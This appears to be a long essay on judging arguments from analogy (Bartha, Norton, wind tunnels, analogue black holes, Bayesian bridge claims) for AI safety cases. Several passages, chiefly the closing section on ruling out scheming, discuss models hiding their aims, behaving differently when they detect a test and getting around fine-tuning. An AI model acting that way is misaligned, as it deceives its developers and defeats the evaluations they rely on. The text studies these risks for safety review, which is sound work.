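The larger problem is that the test is too lenient for a safety case. A critical factor that nobody has checked does not count against the argument, so a developer who never looked for differences does as well as one who looked hard and found none. The test is reasonable for Bartha's purpose, which was to identify ideas worth investigating. But in a safety case the developer has the burden of proof, so the case should list each unchecked critical factor as a defeater until someone checks it.

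### Rules or local facts

The philosopher John Norton thinks it is a mistake to keep refining such tests. *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021) starts with what he calls bare analogy, the inference that two things alike in one respect are alike in another. This inference fails for whales, which resemble fish but have no gills. Requiring a causal link between the two properties in the source doesn't solve the problem, because gills do enable fish to live underwater. Nineteenth-century physicists knew that sound waves need air and water waves need water, and they wrongly inferred from these real causal relations that light waves need a medium too.

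Philosophers respond to such failures by adding conditions, but Norton argues that each new condition brings new difficulties. Hesse's causal condition, for example, requires a rule for deciding what counts as a cause, and philosophers have several competing theories of causation. Norton expects this to continue without end because he thinks no general schema separates good analogies from bad ones. In his view, an inference from analogy is good only if a particular fact about the two systems, which he calls the fact of analogy, justifies it.

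Norton's clearest example is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the moon. Through a telescope, Galileo saw points of light appear in the dark part of the moon, ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, and later merge with it. Mountain peaks on Earth catch the sun in the same way before the plains below. The fact of analogy is that straight rays of sunlight produce the patterns of light and shadow on both bodies. Given that fact, geometry gives a peak's height as √(r² + d²) − r, where r is the moon's radius and d is the distance from the edge of the sunlight to the peak when it is first lit. Galileo estimated that the highest peaks were about four miles high. In a 2011 draft of his chapter on analogy, Norton points out that the Earth plays only a small part in this argument. Galileo could have used a person's head turning in lantern light instead, with the tip of the nose catching the light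 first.

On this view, a reviewer should ask the developer to state the fact that covers both systems and then test it. Engineers do this with the Reynolds analogy, which relates the friction on a fluid in a pipe to the heat the fluid loses to the walls. They write it as f/8 = St, where f measures friction and St measures heat transfer. They found by measurement, without having to weigh similarities against differences, that the equation works only roughly for gases in turbulent flow and fails for liquids in turbulent flow and for smooth flow.

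Bartha replies that Norton often has the order backwards, because the fact of analogy may be what people are using the inference to find. They can see that the result about rectangles makes the one about cubes plausible without knowing any general law that covers both, and anyone who already knew how to apply such a law would not need the analogy. In this case, the law is that when positive numbers have a fixed sum, their product is largest if they are equal. For a rectangle, the numbers are the lengths of the two sides. For a box with sides x, y and z, they are the face areas xy, yz and xz, whose product is the square of the volume.

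The physicists who compared atoms to tuning forks also had no independent evidence that atoms vibrate like tuning forks, so they looked for whole-number ratios between the frequencies of light that atoms emit. Bartha thinks it was reasonable to look, although the idea turned out to be wrong. In *Author's Responses*, Norton (2020) accepts that scientists may discover the fact of analogy only at the end. But he holds that this fact justifies the inference even if the scientist cannot say what it is, and he calls the inference a fallacy if there is no such fact.

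Bartha and Norton disagree less than this suggests, since Bartha accepts that nearly every analogy that ultimately succeeds has such a fact behind it. Bartha's standard suits a team deciding what to investigate. Norton's is closer to what a team needs when deciding whether to rely on the answer, but it is incomplete for a safety case, because a fact that nobody can state does not help a reviewer. The developer has to state this fact as the bridge claim and provide evidence for it. Some logicians ask for a stricter "determination rule", under which systems that match in certain named respects must also match in the inferred one.

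### Worth testing or probable

Much of the dispute depends on what "plausible" means. It can mean that a hypothesis deserves investigation, or that it has some degree of probability. The encyclopedia recommends keeping the two meanings apart, because it is hard to translate one into the other. Charles Darwin used both in a letter of 1860. He thought that the analogy with animal and plant breeding helped to make natural selection probable "in some very slight degree", and that this entitled him to see whether the idea explained a large number of facts, which made up most of his case.

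An improbable hypothesis can be worth testing if the test takes little effort and the stakes are high. Suppose an analogy suggests a one in fifty chance that a model behaves differently when it detects an evaluation. That could easily justify a week of experiments, but not announcing that the model does so.

An analogy needs more support when it is used to reassure than when it is used to warn. Someone who uses one to request another test has to show only that the danger is worth investigating. A developer who uses one to argue that a test is unnecessary has to show that the danger is improbable and how improbable it is, which is a matter for Bayesian confirmation theory. When a safety case calls it "plausible" that a new model will be as honest as the last one, the reviewer should ask whether the writer means "probable" or only "worth testing". If the writer means "worth testing", the claim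 is a reason to run a test, so it can't justify skipping one.

### Morphine and meperidine

The discovery of meperidine, also known as pethidine, is a good test of these checks because the outcome is known. According to *On pethidine* (Mather and Tucker, 2026), Otto Schaumann and the chemist Otto Eisleb were looking for a substitute for atropine, a drug that relaxes spasms. The usual story, that Schaumann was testing compounds chemically similar to morphine, is misleading. Meperidine had no obvious chemical relation to morphine. The clue that it might act like morphine was its effect on mice. Walther Straub had reported in 1911 that a small dose of morphine made a mouse's tail go rigid and bend up over its back, and that other alkaloids (the plant compounds that include morphine) did not.

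| | Source: morphine | Target: meperidine, before tests for pain relief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared feature | Makes a mouse's tail go rigid | Does the same |
| Differences | Comes from the opium poppy | Synthetic, and designed as a substitute for atropine |
| Unknowns | Is addictive | Nobody has checked |
| Inferred feature | Relieves pain | To be tested |

The source relation is that whatever makes the tail go rigid comes with pain relief. The bridge claim is that this also holds for the new drug.

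Counting similarities would have discouraged Schaumann, because he had only one striking similarity to go on and little was known about the drug. Under the textbook guidelines, both facts count against his inference, but its modest conclusion, that the drug might relieve pain, counts in its favour.

The tail effect easily meets Hesse's requirement of an observable similarity. It is less clear that it meets her causal condition, because a stiff tail does not relieve pain. At best the two effects had a common cause, and nobody in the 1930s knew what that cause was or which chemical differences were essential. The comparison would score poorly under structure-mapping, since it involved one isolated effect rather than a connected system of relations. The inference was still correct, so a good analogy does not need an elaborate structure.

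Bartha's test gives the most useful answer. The relation is statistical and seems weak because it comes from a single drug, but Straub's negative results strengthen it considerably. If many substances had stiffened the tails of mice, the effect would have revealed little about this drug. Meperidine shared the critical feature, as far as anyone could identify it, and had no known difference that ruled out pain relief. The hypothesis was therefore worth testing, and the tests were easy to run. Giving the drug to patients for pain based on the tail effect alone would have been reckless.

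Norton would look for the fact of analogy, which here is that both drugs act on the same family of receptors in the nervous system. That was true in the 1930s, but pharmacologists described the receptors only decades later. Even the chemical resemblance emerged after the discovery, when Schaumann concluded in 1940 that morphine contains the same basic structure as the new drug. This supports Bartha's point that an inquiry that began with an analogy can lead to the common structure.

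The tail effect is better evidence that a drug is an opioid than of how well a given dose relieves pain. Meperidine produces the effect but turned out to be much weaker than morphine. *Acute Submaximal Running Potentiates the Straub Tail Response to Meperidine* (Nery, de Souza Santos and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that traced the tail effect and pain relief to different receptor subtypes. In the paper's own experiments, male mice given 8 mg of meperidine per kilogram of body weight showed the tail effect but no detectable pain relief on a hot plate. Males given 12 mg per kilogram showed both, as did females at either dose. With only eight animals in each group, the experiment could have missed a small amount of pain relief in males at the lower dose.

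Morphine is addictive, so the tail effect was also a reason to suspect that meperidine might be. Doctors soon found that it was. A British advertisement in December 1944 still claimed that the drug had "little habit-forming tendency", but by then the US Congress was bringing it under the narcotics laws.

The body turns some meperidine into norpethidine, which can poison the nervous system. Morphine does not produce norpethidine. The tail effect could not reveal this difference, which eventually did more than any other to end meperidine's use in many countries. Doctors needed to know about it to judge whether they could safely use meperidine in place of morphine, even though it was irrelevant to whether meperidine relieves pain.

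## When matched quantities let one system predict another

Bartha's and Hesse's checks can show that some similarities bear on a conclusion, but not whether other features matter too. A determination rule settles this by listing everything the conclusion depends on. If the rule is good and the source matches on everything it lists, the analogy can yield an exact prediction.

### Determination rules

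Davies and Russell, in *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy* (1987), start with two cars of the same make, model, engine and year. If one is worth about $3,500, the other probably is too, but if one is red, that is no reason to think the other is. The cars are equally similar in both inferences, so the difference must come from something else we know, which is that make, model, design, engine, condition and year together determine a car's value but not its colour.

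The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy writes such a rule as Q = F(P₁, …, Pₘ). Q is the feature to infer, the Ps are the features that fix it, and F is a function that nobody needs to know. If the source S and the target T agree on every P, then

Q(S) = F(P₁(S), …, Pₘ(S)) = F(P₁(T), …, Pₘ(T)) = Q(T).

The middle step only swaps equal values, so the argument is deductively valid: if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true.

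The source is still necessary because the rule implies only that two cars alike in these respects have the same value, so someone has to find out what one of them is worth. Davies and Russell require the source to be necessary in this way. If we already knew that every 1982 Mustang of this type was worth $3,500, we could price the second car without looking at the first, and the analogy would be redundant.

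A rule can also change which source to use. In another of their examples, a program has to work out the native language of Jack, a British man who is six feet tall. It has records of Giuseppe, an Italian man of the same height, and Jill, a shorter British woman. Giuseppe matches Jack on more features, but the program has a rule that nationality determines native language, so it picks Jill and answers "English". The rule has an exception for the Swiss but should have more, since some British people grow up speaking Welsh, and for them the same valid argument would give a false answer.

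The rule therefore needs justifying, which according to the encyclopedia is at least as hard as justifying the original analogy. Schaumann had no list of the features that determine whether a drug relieves pain, and researchers test drugs on animals partly to discover reactions that no theory predicted. Walliser and colleagues object that determination rules make analogy purely deductive. That may be a loss for a theory of analogy, but it helps a reviewer, who can look for the uncertainty in one premise.

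Davies and Russell suggest deducing rules from other known facts or inferring them from many cases. Cases alone can mislead, because someone could check a thousand cars that fit the rule and still miss a factor that was the same for all of them. Davies also defined uniformity, a statistical counterpart of determination, in *Determination, uniformity, and relevance* (1988).

### How dimensional analysis supplies a rule

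Physicists and engineers can derive such rules from the fact that laws of nature do not depend on the choice of units. A correct formula for air resistance has to work in feet as well as in metres.

The Buckingham π theorem provides a method for deriving a determination rule from a physical law. Suppose the law relates n physical quantities, f(q₁, …, qₙ) = 0, and their units involve k independent dimensions, such as mass, length and time. The law can then be written as a relation among n − k pure numbers, Φ(π₁, …, πₙ₋ₖ) = 0. Each π is a product of powers of the original quantities, chosen so that the units cancel. Solving for one of them gives the determination rule π₁ = φ(π₂, …, πₙ₋ₖ).

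The lecture notes in FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Flow Similarity and Model Testing* use the drag on a sphere as an example. The drag force F depends on the sphere's diameter D, the speed of the flow U, and the fluid's density ρ and viscosity µ (its resistance to flowing). That makes five quantities and three dimensions, which leaves two pure numbers:

F / (ρU²D²) = φ(ρUD/µ).

The number in brackets on the right is the Reynolds number, which compares the fluid's inertia with its viscous forces. The number on the left is a form of the drag coefficient. Two smooth spheres with the same Reynolds number have the same drag coefficient, even if one is a steel ball in oil and the other a balloon in air. A test on one sphere therefore gives the value of φ for the other, even if φ was not known in advance. The theorem also reduces the number of tests needed. Trying ten values of each of the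 four quantities that drag depends on would take 10,000 tests, while trying ten Reynolds numbers takes ten.

However, the theorem does not supply the list of quantities. The claim that drag depends only on U, D, ρ and µ is a physical one, and the algebra works even if it is false. At high speeds the air compresses, so the speed of sound, a, also matters. Adding it gives six quantities and a third pure number, the Mach number U/a.

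### A one-tenth-scale car

Suppose engineers want to know the drag on a car 4 metres long travelling at 30 m/s. They put a model 0.4 metres long in a wind tunnel filled with ordinary air. The air's density and viscosity are the same for both, so the Reynolds numbers match only if speed times length is the same. For the car, that product is 30 × 4 = 120, so the air must flow past the model at 120 ÷ 0.4 = 300 m/s.

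The speed of sound is about 330 m/s, according to NASA's *similarity parameters*, so the Mach number no longer matches:

| | Full-size car | Model at road speed | Model at ten times road speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 4 m | 0.4 m | 0.4 m |
| Air speed | 30 m/s | 30 m/s | 300 m/s |
| Reynolds number | 8 million | 800,000 | 8 million |
| Mach number | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

Air keeps a nearly constant density as it flows around an object at less than about 200 mph, but near the speed of sound it forms shock waves that change the drag. The fast test would include effects that don't occur when the car is on the road. NASA calls it "completely incorrect" to measure a drag coefficient at 200 mph and apply it at twice the speed of sound. Applying the fast model's coefficient to the slower car would be a similar mistake.

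Engineers have several ways to deal with this, one of which is to raise the air pressure. At ten times normal pressure and the same temperature, air is about ten times as dense, while its viscosity and speed of sound hardly change. The model then matches both numbers at 30 m/s. A larger model would help too, but the National Academies' *Aeronautical Speed Regimes and Test Parameters* warns that a model has to be small enough not to block the flow.

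When engineers can't match every number, they match the one that matters most for the question. In a NASA report on testing with free-flying model aircraft, Wolowicz, Brown and Gilbert (1979) set the test speed by the Mach number if the air compresses appreciably. Otherwise they use the Froude number, U/√(gL), where U is speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and L is length. This number compares inertia with gravity. A one-tenth-scale model has to fly at about a third of the aircraft's speed to match the Froude number, but at ten times its speed to match the Reynolds number in the same air. Since the model can't do both, the engineers have to argue that the mismatch hardly affects what they are measuring.

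They can support that argument by varying the mismatched number. If the model car's drag coefficient stays the same as the Reynolds number rises from 400,000 to 800,000, it may still be the same at 8 million. But this extrapolation can fail, as it does for spheres. The drag coefficient of a smooth sphere is nearly constant for Reynolds numbers from about 1,000 to 200,000, then falls by more than half over a short range because the flow close to the surface becomes turbulent. An engineer who stopped testing at 150,000 would miss this drop and badly overestimate the drag coefficient of a sphere moving fast enough to be past it.

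Partial similarity remains a problem even in a field with well-tested equations. Raju Kulkarni, La Rocca and Veldhuis (2019), in *Degree of similitude estimation for sub-scale flight testing*, propose a way to design model aircraft when full similarity cannot be achieved. They call it an "open challenge" to predict a full-size aircraft's behaviour well from such models.

### Black holes in the laboratory

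Car makers can eventually check wind tunnel results against a real car on a road, but physicists who study a substitute for a black hole can't check their results against a real one. Philosophers disagree about how much physicists can learn about black holes this way.

In the 1970s Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes give off a faint thermal radiation. The radiation from any known black hole would be far too weak to detect. In 1981 William Unruh proposed looking for a similar effect in a fluid. If water runs down a drain faster than sound travels through it, sound can't get back out, just as light can't escape from a black hole. Physicists call such a system a "dumb hole", in the sense of mute. With a suitable flow, the equations for small sound waves have the same form as the equations Hawking used, and they predict thermal radiation in the form of sound.

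Several groups have since reported versions of the effect in water tanks. In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported the quantum version in a Bose-Einstein condensate, a gas so cold that its atoms behave like a single quantum object. He inferred the radiation from entanglement between pairs of sound particles on either side of the horizon. Nobody could do this with a real black hole, because one particle of each pair would be inside it.

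The main reason to doubt Hawking's calculation is the "trans-Planckian problem". Gravity stretches the radiation enormously as it escapes, so the waves that reach a distant observer must have started out much shorter than the Planck length of about 10⁻³⁵ metres. Physicists expect their current theories to fail at that scale. *On the Universality of Hawking Radiation* (Gryb, Palacios and Thébault, 2018) quotes Unruh's view that the derivation is mathematically sound but the frequencies in it are "nonsense physically".

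The calculation for fluids has the same weakness. It traces sound back to wavelengths shorter than the distance between molecules, where the equations for a smooth fluid are certainly wrong. If the fluid radiates anyway, perhaps the small-scale physics doesn't matter for radiation from black holes either.

Dardashti, Thebault and Winsberg (2014), in *Confirmation via Analogue Simulation*, developed this idea into a general argument. Its premises are that one model describes the fluid adequately, another describes the black hole adequately, and the two have the same mathematical form. Physicists can observe the effect in the fluid but not in the black hole. A further premise is "universality", meaning that the effect is insensitive to what the system is made of. Unruh and Ralf Schützhold calculated in 2005 that, under certain conditions, small-scale physics leaves the radiation almost unchanged.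 Experiments in many different media could add evidence. The paper argues that, together, the premises and this evidence could confirm that black holes radiate, not just show that the idea is worth investigating.

Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, reply that the second premise begs the question. Nobody knows whether Hawking's model describes real black holes, which is what physicists hoped to find out. They distinguish the claim that anything the theory accurately describes will radiate from the claim that actual black holes radiate. Laboratory fluids can support only the first. Unruh and Schützhold's conditions don't establish the second, because they include a preferred frame of reference at very small scales. That would violate a symmetry of relativity, and experiments suggest that such a violation is unlikely.

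Engineers have independent evidence that the same fluid equations govern the air around the scale model and the air around the car. But for the black hole, the matching equations belong to two models, and only one of them has been tested.

### What the lab results could add

Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2016) gave a more modest defence in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*. Let M be the claim that Hawking's model describes black holes adequately, and E the laboratory result. They accept that matching equations alone provide no support for M. For someone who sees no connection between the small-scale physics of the two systems, P(M|E) = P(M).

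Suppose this person gives some credence to a general claim, X, that very high-frequency physics does not significantly affect Hawking radiation in any such system. The experiment makes X more probable, and X makes M more probable, so P(M|E) > P(M). The support levels off as physicists add more kinds of fluid, because the evidence affects the probability of M only through X and so can't raise it above P(M|X). Someone who gives M a 70% chance if X is true, and less if it is false, can't get past 70% this way, however many fluids radiate.

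That limit is hard to reconcile with the strongest claims for these experiments. Thébault (2016), in *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?*, suggested that they might eventually provide "conclusive" support, though the published version uses the word "substantial" instead.

Crowther and colleagues object that even the modest version assumes a link between X and black holes. They compare the case to a dispute about consciousness. A functionalist thinks that anything with the right organisation is conscious, perhaps even the population of China as a whole. By the same reasoning, each conscious person we meet would make it slightly more likely that China is conscious. A dualist would answer that observing individual people gives us no evidence about whether China is.

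The objection correctly identifies the assumption, but every inference to something unobserved needs a link of this kind. Dardashti and Hartmann's paper gives the example of experiments that squeeze and heat iron samples to the pressures and temperatures of a planet's core to measure how well they conduct heat. Although nobody can fetch a piece of the Earth's core to check, the results are informative about it because geophysicists have other evidence about its composition and conditions. Lack of access to the target therefore doesn't rule out such an inference, but the black hole case lacks comparable independent evidence for the link.

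Later work has mostly weakened the claims without abandoning them. Thébault, a co-author of the original argument, worked with Gryb and Palacios to compare the universality arguments for Hawking radiation with the successful ones for phase transitions in materials. In materials, consistent theoretical reasons explain both why microscopic details don't matter within one substance and why different substances behave alike. The black hole arguments that explain one of these well explain the other badly.

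Nappo and Cangiotti (2025), in *What's so special about black hole simulations?*, reject both sides' reasoning. They argue that Unruh and Schützhold's result would help only if we had independent evidence that black holes meet its conditions. They also think Crowther and colleagues' objection would rule out Galileo's inference to mountains on the moon, since nobody had confirmed that light travels in straight lines there. Galileo arguably had better grounds, though, for extending a familiar law to the moon than anyone has for extending the behaviour of fluids to the Planck scale.

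Their own argument uses similarities that physicists can recognise without accepting Hawking's model. Both systems have a stable horizon and a maximum speed for waves, and in both the small-scale physics might disturb those waves. They conclude that the experiments can add limited confidence, but significant confirmation would need something else, such as direct observation. This is the most defensible of the three positions because it counts the experiments as evidence without treating the black hole model as already established.

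Physicists also describe the results in different ways. Balbinot and Fabbri (2025), in *Some considerations on BEC analogue black holes*, write that analogue experiments have verified Hawking's prediction, "although in an indirect way". *The Infra-Red Road to Quantum Gravity* (2025) says the experiments validate predictions about how quantum fields behave on a given curved background, and leaves the dynamics of quantum gravity to future theory.

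### What a reviewer should ask for

A developer who claims this kind of support in a safety case should first list the governing quantities and explain why they think the list is complete. Such a list exists for some narrow claims about AI. For example, if a developer runs an exact copy of a model in a second data centre, the weights, input, sampling settings and random seed fix the output, apart from small numerical differences between machines. Test results from one copy then carry over to the other. Giving the second copy web access breaks the match, because web pages become part of its input.

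A successor model has different weights, and nobody has a list of the quantities that must match for one model's honesty to predict another's. Scaling laws, which relate a model's average prediction error to quantities such as its size, don't supply one. The reviewer can test any proposed list by asking the developer to vary something that isn't on it. If the result changes, the list is incomplete.

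The developer also has to prove that the quantities match by measuring each one in both systems. A report on the fast model car that gave only the Reynolds number would show a perfect match and omit the mismatch in Mach number. For each mismatch, the developer should estimate how far and in which direction it could shift the result, and give the range over which anyone has checked that estimate.

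The last step is to test the prediction in the target system. Before the test, the developer should write down a numerical prediction and the error that would count as failure. One good road test can expose a missing quantity that hundreds of wind-tunnel runs would never reveal, but it checks the prediction only near the conditions of that test.

Some of the conditions that matter most in a safety case are too dangerous to create, so the developer is in much the same position as the physicists and should split the conclusion into two claims, as Crowther and colleagues do. Experiments on other systems can support the claim that any model fitting a certain description will behave safely. The claim that this particular model fits the description needs evidence about the model itself.

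## How far an analogy may raise or lower a probability

A developer who wants people to rely on an analogy has to show how probable it makes the conclusion. The usual tool for this is Bayesian confirmation theory, which represents degrees of belief as probabilities and has a rule for updating them on new evidence. Analogies fit this theory badly because they often contain no new evidence.

### The problem of old evidence

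In Bayesian terms, evidence E confirms a hypothesis H, given background knowledge K, if P(H | E and K) is greater than P(H | K). A safety case might argue that a new model can be trusted because the developer's earlier models caused no serious incidents. If the reviewer already knew about this record, it is part of K, so the two probabilities are equal and, on this account, the analogy confirms nothing, however good it is.

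The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes further difficulties. People often use analogies to propose new hypotheses, which have no prior probability (the probability before the evidence) to update. A special rule that let good analogies raise probabilities without new evidence wouldn't help. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that anyone who follows such a rule will accept a set of bets as fair even though it is certain to lose them money.

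One reply is that an analogy helps set the prior. The philosopher Wesley Salmon suggested that analogies are among the main ways to show that a new hypothesis is serious, meaning that its prior should be high enough for later observations to make it the favourite. This avoids the problem of old evidence because the analogy is used before any updating, but it applies only to new hypotheses. Some Bayesians let people revise their priors whenever they think harder about facts they already had. That is probably closer to what happens when a reviewer first notices a parallel, but it comes with no rule for how far to move the prior. Collecting new data about the source also avoids the problem, whether from experiments on a fluid, as Dardashti and colleagues propose for black holes, or on a smaller AI model.

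Treating most analogies in safety cases as a guide to the prior works well enough, provided the reviewer counts each one only once. If an expert is already 90% confident in a new model partly because its predecessors behaved well, reading about those predecessors in the safety case should not raise that confidence to 95%. The simplest precaution is to write down a probability, and the reasons for it, before opening the document.

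### A formula for the bridge claim

Suppose everyone accepts the result in the source, and the source relation has no exceptions. The only doubt about the analogy is then whether the bridge claim is true. Let b be the probability that it is, and let p be the probability of the conclusion if the bridge claim is false. If the bridge claim is true, the conclusion follows, so

P(conclusion) = b × 1 + (1 − b) × p = b + (1 − b)p.

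The remaining doubt is (1 − b)(1 − p). If p is also the probability we would give the conclusion without the analogy, the analogy removes a fraction b of our doubt. We have to get p from another source, such as tests on the target itself.

Suppose other evidence makes a developer 90% confident that a new model is safe in some respect (p = 0.9), and the standard is 99.9%. The developer adds an analogy with an earlier model that was certainly safe in that respect. To meet the standard, the doubt has to fall from 0.1 to 0.001, so 1 − b can be at most 0.01 and b must be at least 0.99. An analogy that is probably right, with b = 0.6, raises the developer's confidence only to 96%.

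Suppose reviewers put the chance of some hazard at 1%, and someone points out an analogy with a system in which the hazard certainly occurred. The reviewers think the bridge claim is probably false and give it a probability of b = 0.2. The probability of the hazard then rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.208, about 21 times the original estimate.

| Probability of the bridge claim, b | Doubt about safety, starting from 10% | Probability of a hazard, starting from 1% |
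| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 9.9% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 8% | 21% |
| 0.6 | 4% | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 99% |

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply a formula of the same form to scientific arguments that a catastrophe is very unlikely. In their example, a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, assuming its argument is sound. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

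Ord and colleagues suspect that more than one in a thousand published papers have serious flaws. They cite a statistical estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. A bridge claim between two AI systems seldom has as much support as a published calculation in physics, so a developer who needs b = 0.99 will usually find it hard to justify.

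### Why it is easier to alarm than to reassure

The formula itself isn't biased towards alarm. It would be just as hard to show by analogy that a catastrophe was 99.9% certain, and Ord and colleagues make the same point about their own version. The difference comes from the probability that must be reached before someone should act differently.

A precaution is worth taking, roughly, if the probability of the loss is greater than the cost of the precaution divided by the size of the loss. If a test costs a thousandth of the loss it would prevent, the threshold is 0.001. Someone who initially gives the hazard a probability of 0.0001 should run the test if an alarming analogy has b of about 0.0009 or more. Someone who starts at 0.1 should skip the test only if a reassuring analogy has b of at least 0.99.

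Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. The burden of proof depends on which error would do more harm. Emergency departments accept many false alarms about heart attacks to avoid missing a real one, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price applies this to AI and concludes that the bar for taking claims of existential risk seriously is very low, and the bar for setting them aside "exceedingly high". He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

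One objection is that this would let anyone block anything by describing a big enough disaster, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price answers that we have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern, and that the probabilities experts give for AI disasters are far from tiny. This answer helps less with analogies, because nobody needs expertise to think of a frightening one. It is usually just as easy to think of one in which the precaution causes the disaster, and when b is very small there is no good way to choose between them. Reviewers should therefore expect an alarming analogy, like any other, to have a stated source relation and no known essential difference. The response should also be in proportion to b.

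A safety case can also contain both kinds of analogy. Suppose a reassuring analogy has b = 0.6 and an alarming one has b = 0.2. Their bridge claims lead to opposite conclusions, so they can't both be true, which leaves a probability of 0.2 that neither is. If p = 0.9 when neither is true, the probability that the system is safe is 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.78. The probability that it is unsafe is then 0.22, more than twice the 0.1 it would be without the analogies, even though the reassuring one is three times as likely to hold.

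### Analogies that share an assumption

A developer with one weak analogy will often add another. Two reassuring analogies might each have b = 0.6, with p = 0.9 if both bridge claims fail. If the bridge claims are independent, both fail with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the remaining doubt is 0.16 × 0.1 = 0.016. If both depend on a single assumption, they hold or fail together, so the remaining doubt is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, the same as with one analogy.

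Most real cases fall in between. Suppose each bridge claim depends on a shared assumption that is 75% likely and a separate one of its own that is 80% likely, so that b is still 0.6. Both claims fail with probability 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.28, and the doubt is 0.028. More analogies of this kind cannot bring the doubt below 0.025, because they all fail if the shared assumption is false. If the analogies were fully independent, six would be enough to reach 99.9%.

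*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) shows how much the unknown overlap between two lines of support can matter. Two lines that each give 49% confidence in a claim together give 74% if they are independent. If nobody knows how they are related, the combined confidence could be anywhere from 49% to 98%.

The shared assumption is often about detection. Anthropic's arguments from its earlier models and from its deliberately misaligned ones both depend on researchers being able to recognise subtle misalignment. If they can't, both arguments are much weaker. A reviewer can look for such overlaps by listing the assumptions behind each bridge claim and checking which appear more than once.

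### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that the source relation has no exceptions. If the conclusion has probability r when the bridge claim is true, the formula becomes br + (1 − b)p. Exceptions weaken reassuring analogies far more than alarming ones. If r is 0.995, no value of b can bring a developer who starts at 90% up to 99.9%. In the alarming example, cutting r to 0.5 still leaves the probability of the hazard at about 11%, roughly eleven times its starting value. A clean record doesn't rule out exceptions, since even a thousand independent trials without a failure are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a failure rate of about 0.3%.

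Assuming that p stays the same when the bridge claim fails is also risky. A developer may be 90% confident in a model on other grounds, but if the comparison with its predecessor fails because the new model is better at hiding things, those other grounds may be unreliable too. If p is only 0.5 in that case, reaching 99.9% requires b = 0.998.

Finally, b has to be the probability of a definite claim, such as "the new model is no more likely than the old one to behave differently when it detects a test." A probability for "the two models are similar enough" isn't useful, because people will disagree about what would make that claim false. The probability of a definite claim may still be hard to estimate, but reviewers can often avoid a precise estimate by calculating the b that the conclusion needs and asking whether anyone would defend a number that high.

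### Numbers in AI safety cases

When researchers put numbers on whole safety cases, they find that small doubts add up quickly. Barrett and colleagues tried this on part of the cyber template, the claim that a developer would detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. The claim depends on seven components, so a developer needs about 99.3% confidence in each to be 95% confident in the claim (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). Multiplying the lower confidence figures that the paper uses as an illustration gives about 20%, while a more cautious method that sums the doubts gives zero.

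One of those figures is 70%, for the bridge claim that an emergency drill represents a real emergency. The paper multiplies it by 80%, the probability it assigns to staff acting in time given the successful drill, to get 56%. This amounts to setting p at zero, which assumes that staff could not act in time unless the drill was realistic. If they had a 50% chance of acting in time even when the drill was unrealistic, the bridge formula would give 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71. Multiplying is a reasonable way to get a cautious lower figure, but it can make an analogy look weaker than it is.

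Someone also has to supply the probabilities. Barrett and colleagues used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see a summary of the panel's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Their experts were 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, playing roles such as economist or policy analyst. On 100 forecasting questions with known outcomes, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those from the forecasting site Metaculus, meaning they more closely matched how often events happened.

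The panel then estimated how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to hold up. Seven got between 62% and 73%, and the eighth, that a model might scheme and get around fine-tuning, got 19%. The averages barely changed when the researchers repeated the exercise ten times. The researchers present this stability as a benefit. It does make the estimates reproducible, but it is poor evidence that they are accurate. Fifty copies of one model have the same training and probably the same blind spots, so they are much like fifty analogies that share an assumption. The nearly equal probabilities for seven quite different defeaters are also suspicious.

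### The evidence needed to rule out scheming

A strict standard can be far from current beliefs, as with scheming, in which a model hides its aims from its developers. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* puts the probability of scheming at about 15% for the first AI systems able to speed up alignment research tenfold. The writer might have guessed about 25% in 2022 and calls the new figure "still high".

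Bayesians measure the strength of evidence by a likelihood ratio, which here is how many times more probable the evidence is if the model is not scheming than if it is. The fall from 25% to 15% corresponds to a ratio of about 1.9. Getting from 15% to 1% would take a ratio of about 17, and getting from 15% to 0.1%, which Clymer and colleagues give as an example of an acceptable risk of catastrophe, would take about 176. Applying that threshold to the probability of scheming is strict, because a scheming model might not cause a catastrophe, especially if its developer monitors it closely.

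A single test is unlikely to supply a ratio like that. If an honest model always passes and a scheming one passes one time in ten, a pass has a ratio of 10. Three independent tests like this would give 1,000, which is more than enough. But a model that recognises one test as a test may well recognise the others, and then the second and third passes add little. The developer also needs a bridge claim from the tests to real use. With p = 0.85, that claim would have to be more than 99.3% probable to bring the chance of scheming down to 0.1% without other evidence.

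### Do the numbers mean anything?

Many safety engineers distrust this kind of arithmetic. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and one a positive view. The most thorough criticism is Graydon and Holloway's (2016) *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a NASA report on twelve such methods. The proposers had mostly shown that their methods gave plausible answers in their own examples. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the examples where they could, then changed the inputs to look for answers that made no sense.

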